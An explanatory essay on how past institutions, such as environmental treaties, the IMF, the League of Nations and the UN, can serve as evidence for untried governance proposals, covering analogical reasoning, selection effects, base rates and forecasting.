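# What past institutions can teach about governance proposals that have never been tried

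## How a past institution can be evidence about an untried one

People who design institutions usually argue from older ones. An institution is a durable set of rules by which people or states order their dealings, together with any body that administers those rules. Central banks, courts, and treaties with their secretariats are examples. A proposal is an institution that nobody has tried, so people have to judge its effects in advance. Its advocates and critics therefore turn to precedents, which are past or existing institutions that serve as evidence about the new one. Their dispute is partly about history, meaning whether the older institution achieved anything, and partly about inference, meaning whether the same thing would happen again elsewhere.

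The political scientist Julia Morse observes in *A Systematic Approach to Institutional Mimicry* (2025) that states have built hundreds of multilateral bodies in the past 80 years, yet policymakers keep returning to a handful of famous ones as precedents. Calls for scientific cooperation cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Calls to manage the risks of artificial intelligence often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Morse uses the term "institutional mimicry" for designing a new body by copying the structure of an existing one. Mimicry saves time because negotiators start with a working model of membership, voting and monitoring. But it can also lead them to choose a model before they have discussed what problem the new body should solve. People who want "an IPCC for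 AI" have already assumed that the problem is a lack of knowledge, while those who want an IAEA for AI have assumed that it is a security threat.

### What "it worked" can mean

"It worked" can mean that the body survived, that its members complied with its rules, that they changed their behaviour because of the rules, or that the problem shrank. An institution can easily meet one of these standards and not another. For example, a treaty can have perfect compliance and change nothing, and a body can change a good deal even if some members break its rules. The term "effectiveness" is best used only for how much an institution changes the problem it exists to solve, compared with what would have happened without it.

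That comparison matters whichever meaning is intended. Survival is impressive only if similar bodies usually close, and a cheap committee may last for decades because nobody bothers to abolish it. A country can comply with a treaty without changing what it does. *How compliance understates effectiveness* points out that the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate measured emissions cuts against 1990, just before the Soviet economy collapsed, so Russia had already made huge reductions before the treaty required any. A problem can shrink because of a recession or a new technology, and it can grow under an effective institution if it would otherwise have grown faster.

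Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without the institution, so they have to estimate it. In *Intergovernmental Institutions*, a review of research on environmental treaties, Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues call this the "no-regime counterfactual". They also ask researchers to trace the sequence of decisions to show that the institution, and not something that happened alongside it, produced the difference in outcomes.

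Conclusions about a past institution's effect can depend heavily on the estimate of what would have happened without it. Under the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, European states and Canada agreed to cut sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, found that the countries that ratified it cut their emissions significantly, but that the protocol had no discernible effect on those emissions. Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, concluded that the protocol did reduce emissions. Isaksen compared each ratifying country with a weighted mix of countries that had not ratified, choosing the weights so that the mix's emissions before 1980 matched the real country's as closely as possible. After 1980 the two diverged, and emissions in the ratifying countries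 were 23 per cent below those of the mixes after five years and 22 per cent below after ten.

Isaksen traces most of the disagreement to method. A recent study that found no effect had allowed each country its own long-run trend, which absorbs a gradual treaty effect. Isaksen's own estimate also becomes small and statistically insignificant if the effect is measured from 1987, when the protocol entered into force. Isaksen attributes this to governments cutting emissions early, in expectation of the protocol, but mentions the alternative that countries with falling emissions were more willing to ratify. The artificial twins seem the better tool, and Isaksen finds reductions of similar size for two sister protocols on other pollutants. But the 22 per cent figure covers a whole decade of diplomacy that began with a framework convention in 1979, so copying only the protocol's text would reproduce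 only a fraction of what may have worked.

### The argument from likeness

Suppose that the precedent did work. The argument to the proposal then has a simple form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out for analogies in general:

1. The precedent and the proposal are alike in certain known respects.
2. The precedent had a certain result.
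3. So the proposal will have that result, or one like it.

An argument of this form can have true premises and a false conclusion, and nobody has found a rule that separates the good ones from the bad. Counting likenesses and subtracting differences fails because many likenesses have no bearing on the result. For example, the philosopher Peter Achinstein noted that "has the same colour as", among swans, obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as", among line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect line segments of the same length to do so.

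The philosopher of science Mary Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation in an analogy. If the features of a past institution are listed in one column and those of a proposed institution in another, horizontal relations are the similarities between the columns, such as both bodies having inspectors or reporting to a parliament. Vertical relations connect the features within one column to that institution's results. Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal, so a similarity supports a conclusion about the proposed institution only if the shared feature helped cause the result in the past one.

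Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009) starts from the vertical relations, which connect the features of a case to its result, and sets two requirements. First, the arguer must explain how the shared features led to the result in the precedent. Second, the arguer must have reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case and that there is no critical disanalogy. A disanalogy is a difference that affects whether the same result would follow, so we can't tell which differences are disanalogies until someone has explained why the precedent succeeded.

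Suppose a country sets up an inspectorate for its coal mines, and within ten years deaths underground fall by half, while they stay level in similar countries without one. Most of the deaths had come from roof falls, and an inspector can spot a badly propped roof and close the tunnel the same day. Ministers now propose inspectorates for slate mines and for theatres. Slate mines have much in common with coal mines, including underground work, the same owners, the same safety statute and the same scale of fines. But slate miners in this country die mostly of lung disease after twenty years of breathing dust, and a single visit reveals little about that. Theatres share none of these features with coal mines, but people die in them when a fire breaks out and an exit is locked. An inspector can spot a locked exit as easily as a bad roof prop, and can close the theatre that night. The coal inspectorate's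 record is therefore good evidence for the theatre proposal and poor evidence for the slate one.

In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) similarly defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. The shared relation must also be of the right kind, because some similarities count against the conclusion. The encyclopedia's example is life on Mars. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps they could live on Mars. Today's frozen Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but it is less likely to support microbes because cold hinders life. In the same way, if the coal inspectorate succeeded despite having only six inspectors, a proposal that also provides for six resembles it more closely than one that provides for more, but is less likely to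 succeed.

Hesse's demand for a known cause may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and inferred that pointed rods would attract lightning too. His argument was good even though no known cause linked the twelve properties to attraction by points. But it rested on a strong correlation, which a single institution cannot show, because with one case nobody can tell a correlation from an accident.

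### Conditions that stay behind

Even a correct causal story usually leaves things out. A smoke alarm saves a sleeping family if its battery is charged and someone is near enough to hear it, and the family afterwards credits the alarm. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, calls such conditions support factors: without them the cause doesn't act at all. Cartwright puts the point in an equation. Let *Y* be the outcome and *X* the policy:

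*Y* = *a* + *bX* + *W*

Here *a* is a starting level, *b* represents the support factors, and *W* stands for all the other causes that add to the outcome. A good experiment that raises the policy from *x′* to *x* measures the average of *b* in the population under study, multiplied by *x* − *x′*. That average depends on how many people in the population had the support factors, so it is not a fixed property of the policy. Where the support factors are missing, *b* is zero and no amount of the policy will change the outcome.

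Cartwright's main case is a nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which taught mothers how to feed young children and supplied extra food. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited this and other nutrition programmes with half to three-quarters of the fall. Bangladesh then copied the design. After six years, one assessment found malnutrition as common inside the project's areas as outside, although the mothers had learned the lessons fairly well. Families had often given the child the project's food and passed the child's usual share to someone else. The project had also often taught mothers who did not decide what the child ate, because in rural Bangladesh men do the shopping, and in joint households the mother-in-law runs the kitchen.

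Cartwright classifies this failure differently, as a slip between abstract and concrete descriptions, because the same sack of food was "supplementary feeding" in Tamil Nadu and a substitute for dinner in Bangladesh. For someone judging a proposal, the distinction makes little difference. The design didn't mention the mother's control over her child's food because everyone in Tamil Nadu could take it for granted, but that condition did not hold in Bangladesh. Cartwright (2013) argues in *Knowing what we are talking about* that evidence from one place counts in another only if the policy can play the same causal role in both and a full set of support factors is present for at least some people in the new place.

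Treaties have support factors too. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the fur seal treaty of 1911 was effective because its negotiators had Russia and the United States pay Canada and Japan to stop hunting altogether, instead of settling for an exchange of promises to hunt less. A planner who learned from the treaty only that states can ban a profitable hunt would overlook the role of those payments.

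### Cases that select themselves

A selection effect is a misleading result that arises because the observed cases differ from the rest. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrate it with school orchestras. A school board member who favours cuts attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has not considered how hard the pieces were, and an orchestra with little time to rehearse chooses easier music.

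Downs and colleagues were responding to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and who inferred that future treaties could do without it as well. They reply that states choose which treaties to make, and that if most treaties ask for little more than governments would have done anyway, high compliance shows only that the treaties were easy to keep. They measure a treaty's difficulty by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done in its absence. Mitchell and colleagues accept that compliance alone proves little, but they also point to many documented cases in which states did less environmental harm than they would have done without the institution. The selection effect is therefore a reason to discount a precedent's good record until someone has checked its depth, but not to dismiss it.

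Selection also works on memory. If designers know a few famous bodies out of hundreds, they know mostly the ones that lasted.

### Coordination and collaboration

Two treaties can look alike on paper but address different kinds of problem. In a coordination problem, nobody gains by breaking the rule once it exists. Drivers, for example, don't much mind which side of the road they use, as long as everyone uses the same one. In a collaboration problem, everyone gains from a common rule but is tempted to break it. Flatmates who share a kitchen all want it clean, but each would rather the others cleaned it. *Coordination and collaboration*, an analysis of cooperation among self-interested states, argues that coordination is self-enforcing and can rest on convention alone, while collaboration needs more formal arrangements.

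Morse sorts international bodies along these lines. Shared airspace codes address a coordination problem. Many technical standards, such as those in telecommunications, do too, but states may disagree over which standard to adopt because switching will cost some more than others. Climate change is a collaboration problem in which a state can benefit from other states' emissions cuts without making its own. In trade, a state that cheats by keeping its barriers up directly hurts the industries of states that lowered theirs, and Morse expects such cases to need stronger monitoring. The success of an aviation code is therefore little evidence that states would keep an agreement that each had reason to evade.

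Depth also matters within collaboration. Downs and colleagues model two states that start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to equal cuts. Either can gain by cheating until the other retaliates by raising its own tariff for some number of periods. As the cuts deepen, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty, so deterring it takes longer retaliation. Two periods are enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, including an interest rate of 5 per cent, but the pattern is a reason for caution in arguing from a modest treaty to an ambitious one, even when states have kept the modest one for a long time.

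### Four uses of a precedent

A precedent must resemble the proposal more closely to support a stronger conclusion about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's guidelines for analogies include the general rule that a weaker conclusion makes an analogy more plausible.

The most demanding way to use a past institution is as a blueprint, where the designer copies its structure and expects the same result. That expectation is justified only if the causes of the original success are known and can operate in the new setting, the support factors are in place, and the temptation to cheat is of the same kind and about as strong. Copying only the visible structure can do harm. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes how governments adopt the outward forms of organisations that function elsewhere, which hides the fact that their own do not function.

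A past institution can show that something is possible without closely resembling the proposal. If a critic says that states never give up a profitable hunt, the fur seal treaty is enough to refute the claim. The treaty only has to share the feature that the critic called an insuperable obstacle. This shows only that the idea is worth considering, not how likely it is to succeed.

A past failure can also serve as a warning about a proposal, provided the proposal shares the cause of that failure. Other similarities matter little. Success requires many conditions and lacking one can cause failure, so a well-understood failure often applies to a new case more easily than an equally well-understood success. The warning is also easier to answer, by showing that the cause is absent. The Bangladesh project is a warning to anyone who plans to teach people who don't control their family's food, but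 it matters little where mothers do the shopping.

Finally, a precedent can be one case in a base rate, the share of successes among all institutions of a given kind. It only has to belong to the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the rate, and nobody has to know why it succeeded or failed. But a single case shows almost nothing, and the rate depends heavily on who compiled the list of cases and how. A list of well-known institutions leaves out those that closed unnoticed, so a success rate based on it will be too high.

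## How often international institutions work and how well people forecast from analogies

Researchers have tried to estimate base rates from lists of cases that include more than the famous ones. For treaties, the largest effort is a review that the legal scholar Steven Hoffman led over ten years and published in 2022. Hoffman's team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records, according to his account for Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for global democracy. They found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. His co-author Mathieu Poirier told the science magazine Nautilus that only about 82 of these gave enough detail to pool their results, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

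### What the treaty studies found

The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that trade and finance treaties had measurable effects in the intended direction, but they found no such effects for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. The protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that the team had planned the comparison of policy domains before seeing the results, so the contrast is unlikely to come from trying out groupings until one looked interesting.

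Outside trade and finance, the team also found that treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, tended to have larger effects, while complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no detectable difference. Poirier told Nautilus that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, and that treaties among a few countries seemed to achieve more than those with hundreds of signatories. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

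That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A Z-statistic depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. Suppose one treaty raises trade by 2 per cent, with a standard error of 0.5 because records exist for thousands of pairs of countries. Its Z is 4, which is strong evidence of an effect. Another treaty cuts a pollutant by 20 per cent, but only thirty countries have records and the standard error is 15. Its Z is about 1.3, and most researchers would say they had found nothing. Trade is unusually easy to measure, so some of its lead may come from better data. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties in the other domains may have had too few rigorous studies to show their benefits.

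Some treaties may also do well even if the average effect in their domain is near zero, as Isaksen's estimate that the Helsinki Protocol cut sulphur emissions by about a fifth suggests for environmental treaties. And 53 treaties are a tiny and probably unrepresentative part of the more than 250,000 that exist, since researchers tend to study well-known, well-documented ones. The members' own assessments cannot simply stand in for research on the rest. Selin and Selin (2026), in *How to evaluate a global environmental agreement*, describe evaluations of treaty effectiveness as political processes, which the parties use to learn and to hold each other to account.

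### Who signs

Another possible explanation for the finding about enforcement is that governments accept sanctions more readily when they already intend to keep the rules. Downs and colleagues raised this selection effect as an objection to arguments based on high compliance rates. The effect can be large. Suppose that 50 of 100 states sign a treaty, and that 45 of the signatories follow its rule but 15 of the other 50 states do. The treaty appears to raise compliance from 30 to 90 per cent. But if 40 of the signatories would have followed the rule anyway, the treaty changed the behaviour of five states, or 10 per cent of the signatories.

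Political scientists have debated this point using one article of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. States that accept Article VIII promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Beth Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that states that had accepted the article were less likely to impose such restrictions, and argued that the legal commitment was the reason. Jana von Stein (2005) replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that states that accept the article already differ from the rest, partly in ways researchers cannot observe. Once von Stein's model allowed for those differences, most of the apparent effect of accepting the article disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins responded the same year in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They compared states that accepted the article with states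 that did not but had closely resembled them beforehand, and still found an effect.

Neither method is conclusive, because matching removes only the differences that someone has measured, and von Stein's approach, which also covers unmeasured ones, depends on statistical assumptions about how they behave. The article probably attracted states that were ready for it and then made it harder for them to turn back. When mainly willing states have joined a treaty, its raw compliance rate is best treated as an upper limit on what it achieved.

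States unwilling to comply sometimes join too, which biases the results against the treaty. Poirier and Hoffman found that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was the treaty with the most harmful associations, including an increase in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them. If so, some of the apparent harm may reflect which governments signed and trends already under way in their countries. Treaty design also affects which states join. Bernauer, Koubi and colleagues (2013) found that states were more likely to join treaties that offered them assistance.

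The timing of the measured effects can be read in the same two ways. Poirier and Hoffman report that studies find larger effects when they date a treaty from its signing than from its ratification or entry into force. They infer that negotiation itself may change how governments behave. But the governments that negotiate may also be the ones already changing their behavior, in which case the studies would credit negotiation with a change that was already under way.

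The review also has a selection problem, because it covers only treaties that states agreed to make. A proposal that has gone untried for decades may be untried because the states whose support it needs reject it. In that case, the record of adopted treaties is some evidence of how the proposal would do if those states changed their minds, but very little evidence of whether they will.

### Organisations that close, stall or change

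Another way to calculate a base rate is to count which organisations survive. The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that 218 of 561 intergovernmental organisations created since 1815, or 39 per cent, had ceased to exist. Debre and Dijkstra (2020) start from this count in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*. Because the count covers two centuries, even a low annual rate of closure could produce a total that high. If an organisation has a 1 per cent chance of closing each year, its chance of closing within 50 years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. The count therefore does not contradict the political scientist Julia Gray, who writes that international organisations very rarely die outright (Gray 2026, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*).

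Nearly half of the 218 merged with another body or gave way to a successor rather than simply ending. In a sample of 150 organisations, Debre and Dijkstra found that 89 were still alive in 2014, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by a new body and 9 had been absorbed into an existing one. So 41 per cent no longer existed in their original form, but only 24 per cent had died without a successor. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade regime, was replaced by the World Trade Organization in 1995, which counts as a failure in survival statistics. Yet in the treaty review, GATT had two of the largest intended effects on social outcomes, reducing child labour and easing migration to new member countries.

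It can be hard to tell whether an institution died or was replaced. In *Governance abhors a vacuum*, Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild (2023) compared two standard datasets and found that they disagree about what followed in a fifth of terminated cases. One lists the League of Nations as replaced by the United Nations, and the other lists it as dead. The researchers also traced what happened to the functions, staff and property of 26 major organisations that had closed. Other institutions took over everything in nine cases and some of it in twelve, and only five organisations disappeared entirely. These figures give more reason to expect states to keep cooperating on a problem than the count of closures does.

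International organisations can survive for reasons unrelated to their results. The only factor that Debre and Dijkstra could link to an organisation's death was the size of its secretariat. Organisations with more than 50 staff were less likely to die, and one reason they give is that officials work to keep their employer going. The finding is somewhat shaky, because exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the missing numbers were for organisations that had failed. Where the literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff, they coded the organisation as small, which could make small organisations look more fragile than they are.

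Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined whether organisations were active, not just whether they survived. Her sample was 70 organisations that aimed to create free-trade areas among their members, followed between 1948 and 2013. For each organisation, she estimated how much its members should trade, given the size of their economies, the distance between them, and any shared border, language or colonial past. An organisation counted as alive in a given year if it met and its members traded at least that much. If it was active but they traded less, it was a "zombie", and if it was inactive, it was dead. About 52 per cent counted as alive, 38 per cent as zombies and 10 per cent as dead.

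These labels do not measure effectiveness, and Gray does not claim they do. Suppose the estimate for one group is 10 billion dollars of trade a year. Its members trade 9 billion, but would have traded only 6 billion without the organisation. The organisation counts as a zombie even though it raised trade by half. A second group has the same estimate, and its members trade 12 billion but would have done so anyway. Its organisation counts as alive. The 38 per cent also calls for caution because a regression line runs through the middle of the data, so many groups will normally fall below it however well their organisations perform.

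An organisation can also fail at its original task and succeed at another. The Economic Community of West African States did little to free trade after 1975, but by Gray's account it later built what many regard as the most effective peacekeeping system in Africa. Inactivity can be useful too. In her newer guide, Gray replaces the three categories with four (life, stagnation, change and decline) and warns that none of them shows whether an organisation is doing its job. Her example is the body the United States set up in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid to Europe. It stagnated when the aid ran out, and an observer in 1958 would have had good reason to write it off, but its members kept meeting and in 1961 turned it into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

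### Tests of judgement by analogy

Most people who argue about proposals do not consult such datasets. They think of a case that seems similar. Green (2004), in *Structured analogies in forecasting*, describes a test of whether this works, and whether a more disciplined version works better. Green and the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong asked experts to predict the decisions that the parties had made in eight real conflicts. Some experts simply used their judgement. Others followed a procedure:

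1. List as many analogous cases as possible.
2. Rate how similar each one is to the conflict in question.
3. Match the outcome of each case to one of the possible outcomes of the conflict.

An administrator, rather than the experts, then derived the forecast from these answers. For a nurses' strike, an expert might list three earlier strikes, and the administrator might forecast the same outcome as in the one the expert had rated most similar.

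Experts who used their judgement alone were right 32 per cent of the time, only slightly better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 60 per cent among experts who had thought of at least two analogies on their own and had direct experience of the closest one. Letting experts work together did not make their forecasts more accurate.

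The improvement is useful, but more than half of the structured forecasts were still wrong. Eight conflicts are also a small sample, however many experts take part, because one conflict with an obvious parallel can raise everybody's score. The 60 per cent figure is the hardest to interpret, because the experts with two analogies and relevant experience were not a random group and may simply have known more about that kind of conflict. Predicting an institution's effects is probably harder still. The parties to a conflict eventually make a decision that anyone can check against the forecast, whereas the effect of a treaty remains an estimate even decades later.

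In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examines how American officials used analogies when they decided in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send large numbers of ground troops to the South. Khong used declassified records and interviews, and concluded that the Korean War of 1950–53 was the most influential precedent. Officials learned from it that the United States could stop a communist advance from the north, but also that China might enter the war if American forces pushed too far. Khong argues that this explains why they chose gradual escalation over both withdrawal and a much heavier attack.

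George Ball, the under secretary of state, objected to the comparison with Korea because South Korea had had a stable government and faced an open invasion, while South Vietnam had weak governments and an internal rebellion. Ball preferred the precedent of France, which had lost its own war in Vietnam in 1954. His colleagues dismissed it, arguing mainly that France had been a divided colonial power. Sceptics say that leaders choose a policy first and look for a precedent afterwards. Khong replies that officials used the same analogies in private, where they had less need to persuade the public, and that the Korean lesson explains why they chose the particular option they did. That is a reasonable answer, although officials also have to persuade each other in private. Khong found more broadly that officials tended to pick precedents for superficial similarities and then kept using them when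 others pointed out the differences.

Incidental details can be enough to prompt an analogy. In *Seeing the Past in the Present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich gave students an imaginary crisis in which a small democracy faced attack by a hostile neighbour, and asked what the United States should do. The students read otherwise similar versions with different details. In one, refugees fled in railway boxcars and the briefing took place in Winston Churchill Hall, which called the Second World War to mind. In another, they fled in small boats and the hall was named after Dean Rusk, secretary of state during the Vietnam War. Students who read the version with echoes of the Second World War recommended a more forceful response, although the hall's name had no bearing on whether intervention would succeed. Similarly, a proposed institution is no more likely to succeed because it shares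 the International Atomic Energy Agency's "agency" title and would have a board of governors in Vienna.

The first step of the structured procedure therefore looks especially valuable. Someone who has to list five cases is less likely to stop at the first one that comes to mind, and five cases with known outcomes are the beginning of a base rate.

### Combining a base rate with a precedent

Probability theory gives a way to use a base rate and a precedent together. The forecaster begins with the odds that a proposal of this kind will work, and multiplies them by how much more likely it is that someone would find the precedent if the proposal would work than if it would fail:

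new odds = old odds × (chance of finding the precedent if the proposal would work ÷ chance of finding it if the proposal would fail)

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 25 per cent of similar institutions have worked, so the odds that a new proposal will work are 1 to 3. Its advocates then find an encouraging precedent. They had a 60 per cent chance of finding one if the proposal would work and a 40 per cent chance if it would fail, so the precedent is 1.5 times as likely in the first case. The odds become 1.5 to 3, or 1 to 2, and the probability that the proposal will work rises from 25 to 33 per cent.

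The multiplier is small because advocates can search through hundreds of institutions, and a determined search will often turn up a success that looks relevant even if the proposal is a bad one. A precedent should get a larger multiplier if its success depended on causes and support factors that the proposal shares, since fewer bad proposals would have a precedent like that. Additional precedents multiply the odds again only if they are independent. Two independent precedents at 1.5 each would bring the probability to 43 per cent. If the second body was a copy of the first and succeeded for the same reasons, the probability should stay close to 33 per cent.

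The starting figure matters at least as much:

| Base rate in the reference class | After a precedent 1.5 times as likely if the proposal would work | After a precedent 3 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 25% |
| 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% |

With a base rate of 10 per cent, even the stronger precedent raises the forecast only to 25 per cent, which is where someone using a more favourable reference class would have started. Two people who agree completely about a precedent can therefore still disagree about the proposal because they started from different base rates.

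Every case belongs to many classes with different success rates, and there is no general rule for choosing among them. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. For example, four states might propose a treaty to limit fishing, with fines for any member that exceeds its quota. As a maritime or environmental treaty, it belongs to groups in which Poirier and Hoffman found no measurable effect. As a treaty with enforcement and very few members, it belongs to groups that did better. Poirier and Hoffman report average effects, not the share of treaties that worked, so their review does not supply a percentage for the first column of the table. Gray does give a percentage, but his 52 per cent is the share of trade bodies that were active and whose members traded as much as expected, so it does not measure success at limiting a catch.

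If the class is narrowed until every member closely resembles the proposal, it will contain few cases. If the true success rate is 25 per cent, a random sample of 100 institutions will give an estimate with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, while a sample of 8 will have one of about 15. A sensible compromise is to start from a broad class, adjust for the few features known to be connected with success, and repeat the calculation with another plausible class to see how much the estimate changes. The forecaster should also choose the class before looking at the favoured precedent, to avoid defining the class to include that precedent and then counting it again as separate evidence.

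## Government within states as a model for order between states

People know the government they live under better than any other institution, and planners have often used it as a model for preventing war. Within a peaceful country, courts settle disputes, the police arrest people who use violence, and most citizens go unarmed. States have no government above them, and they keep armies and sometimes fight. The domestic analogy is the argument that institutions which keep order within states would also keep order between them.

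The international relations scholar Hidemi Suganami traced the history of this argument. Suganami (1985), in *Domestic analogy in proposals for world order, 1814-1945*, illustrates it with the reasoning of James Lorimer, a nineteenth-century law professor at Edinburgh:

1. Experience shows that people need a government with a legislature, courts and an executive if they are to live together in an orderly way.
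2. States are like people.
3. So states need an international government with the same three branches.

A plan based on the domestic analogy can leave states sovereign and give them a court or a police force, or it can merge them into a world state. A world state doesn't fit the analogy well, because after the merger there would be no separate states to compare with people. Suganami still counts it as a use of the analogy because the reasoning is so similar.

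Agencies that promote welfare across borders often appear in the same plans, but the argument for most of them is different. An agency that reduces unemployment in ten countries helps individual people who are out of work. Its supporters only have to show that national governments can't solve the problem separately. They don't have to claim that states are like people, so the usual objections to the domestic analogy don't apply.

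### Planners and their own constitutions

Suganami found that planners tended to copy the constitution of their own country, or one they knew at first hand. In 1814 the French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon proposed a European parliament with a king, lords and commons, a forerunner of today's proposals for a world parliamentary assembly. He said his model was the English constitution, but Suganami thinks it may equally have been the charter France had adopted a few months earlier. William Ladd, who founded the American Peace Society, wanted a Congress of Nations and a Court of Nations, kept separate as Congress and the courts are in the United States. Lorimer's international legislature resembled the British Parliament. His critic Johann Bluntschli, a professor at Heidelberg, apparently started from the German constitution of 1871 and gave six great powers jointly the dominant position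 that Prussia held in it.

These planners did not always name their real models. Ladd knew little about the old Swiss Confederation but cited it anyway, probably because it had united people of different languages and religions and so looked more relevant to the world than his own country did. The precedent an advocate cites may therefore be little evidence of where the design came from or why it took the form it did.

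Events also influenced which parts of domestic government the planners copied. Ladd left out an executive because he thought states would obey the law for fear of disgrace, which had made duels rare in New England. Many international lawyers were similarly confident before 1914. Franz von Liszt wrote in the first ten editions of his textbook that coercion had no place in international law. In the eleventh, published in 1918, he called introducing coercion the greatest problem for the future. Nineteenth-century planners had designed legislatures in minute detail, but planners during the First World War mostly neglected legislatures and concentrated on settling disputes and punishing states that went to war.

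### What the League and the United Nations borrowed

Several parts of the Covenant, the founding treaty of the League of Nations, came from domestic models. President Woodrow Wilson and his adviser Edward House wrote a guarantee of each member's territory and independence that closely follows the American constitution's promise to protect every state against invasion. Robert Cecil, who led the British Foreign Office's work on the League, argued for a permanent court on the grounds that the rule of law had developed quickly in England after the Wars of the Roses because courts already existed. The mandate system, under which League members governed former German and Ottoman territories, drew on the law of trusts and guardianship.

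The rule that states must wait before going to war had a less direct domestic origin. A British group around Lord Bryce took it from treaties that the American secretary of state William Jennings Bryan had recently negotiated. The group could therefore present the rule as an extension of existing practice. But Bryan had first thought of compulsory investigation as a way to settle labour disputes.

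The designers of the United Nations (UN) seldom argued from domestic government, because they could revise the League instead. The main exception was enforcement, for which President Franklin Roosevelt wanted the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China to act as "Four Policemen". He also told the Soviet ambassador that a state should not vote on its own dispute, just as a husband and wife who quarrel put their case to a judge and do not vote on it. The UN Charter applies that rule to votes on peaceful settlement but not to votes on enforcement.

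Other features of the UN owed little or nothing to the analogy. The article on self-defence was mainly a concession to Latin American governments, and the great powers insisted on their veto to protect their own freedom of action. Supporters of specialised agencies such as the Food and Agriculture Organization argued mostly that some economic and social problems needed management above the national level.

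### Collective security as a copy of policing

In a collective security arrangement, all members treat an attack on one of them as a matter for them all and act together against the attacker. Elihu Root, a former American secretary of state, explained the domestic model in a letter to House. Neighbours have no say when one person breaks a contract with another, but when one person assaults another, they all have an interest in the attacker's arrest because their own safety depends on restraining violence. International law had treated war like a broken contract, and Root wanted states to treat it like an assault.

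The Covenant accordingly made any war a concern of the whole League. If a member went to war in breach of its rules, the others had to cut off trade and finance, and could choose to use force. The prospect of this response was meant to deter governments from starting wars. But the League had no police, so each member had to decide whether a breach had occurred and bear the cost of its own sanctions. That created a collaboration problem, since every member gained if the others punished an aggressor but was tempted to leave the expense to them.

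The first major test came in September 1931, when Japanese officers blew up a short stretch of a Japanese-owned railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, blamed Chinese soldiers, and used the incident as a pretext to occupy the region. China appealed to the League. In October its Council voted 13 to 1 for a Japanese withdrawal, but the decision had to be unanimous, and Japan voted against it. A commission of inquiry reached Manchuria in April 1932, after Japan had set up a client state there. In February 1933 the League's Assembly adopted a report based on the commission's findings by 42 votes to 1. Japan kept Manchuria and announced that it would leave the League, which imposed no sanctions.

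The League did much more when Italy invaded Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, on 3 October 1935. Within days the Council found that Italy had broken the Covenant, and about fifty members agreed. In November most of them stopped selling Italy arms, lending it money and buying its goods. But they did not ban oil sales, and nobody closed the Suez Canal to Italian troopships. Britain and France wanted Italy's help against Germany, and in December their foreign ministers secretly agreed on a plan to give Italy much of Abyssinia. A public outcry ended the plan, but Italian troops entered the capital in May 1936 and the League lifted its sanctions in July.

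The League's failure in Abyssinia is more informative than its failure in Manchuria, which its defenders could blame on distance, slow procedure and disputed facts. In 1935 the League identified Italy as the aggressor within a week of the invasion. According to Hitler's interpreter, Paul Schmidt, Mussolini later said that an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw within a week. The remark is second-hand, but it suggests that the members had the means to stop him and chose not to use them.

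Roosevelt concluded that the League had lacked an enforcer. He told Stalin in 1943 that the Four Policemen could have closed the Suez Canal and prevented Mussolini's attack. The UN's designers moved several powers from individual members to a central body:

| | League Covenant | UN Charter |
|---|---|---|
| Legality of war | Banned in some circumstances | Members may not use or threaten force, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it |
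| Who decides whether to enforce | Each member for itself | The Security Council, for all members |
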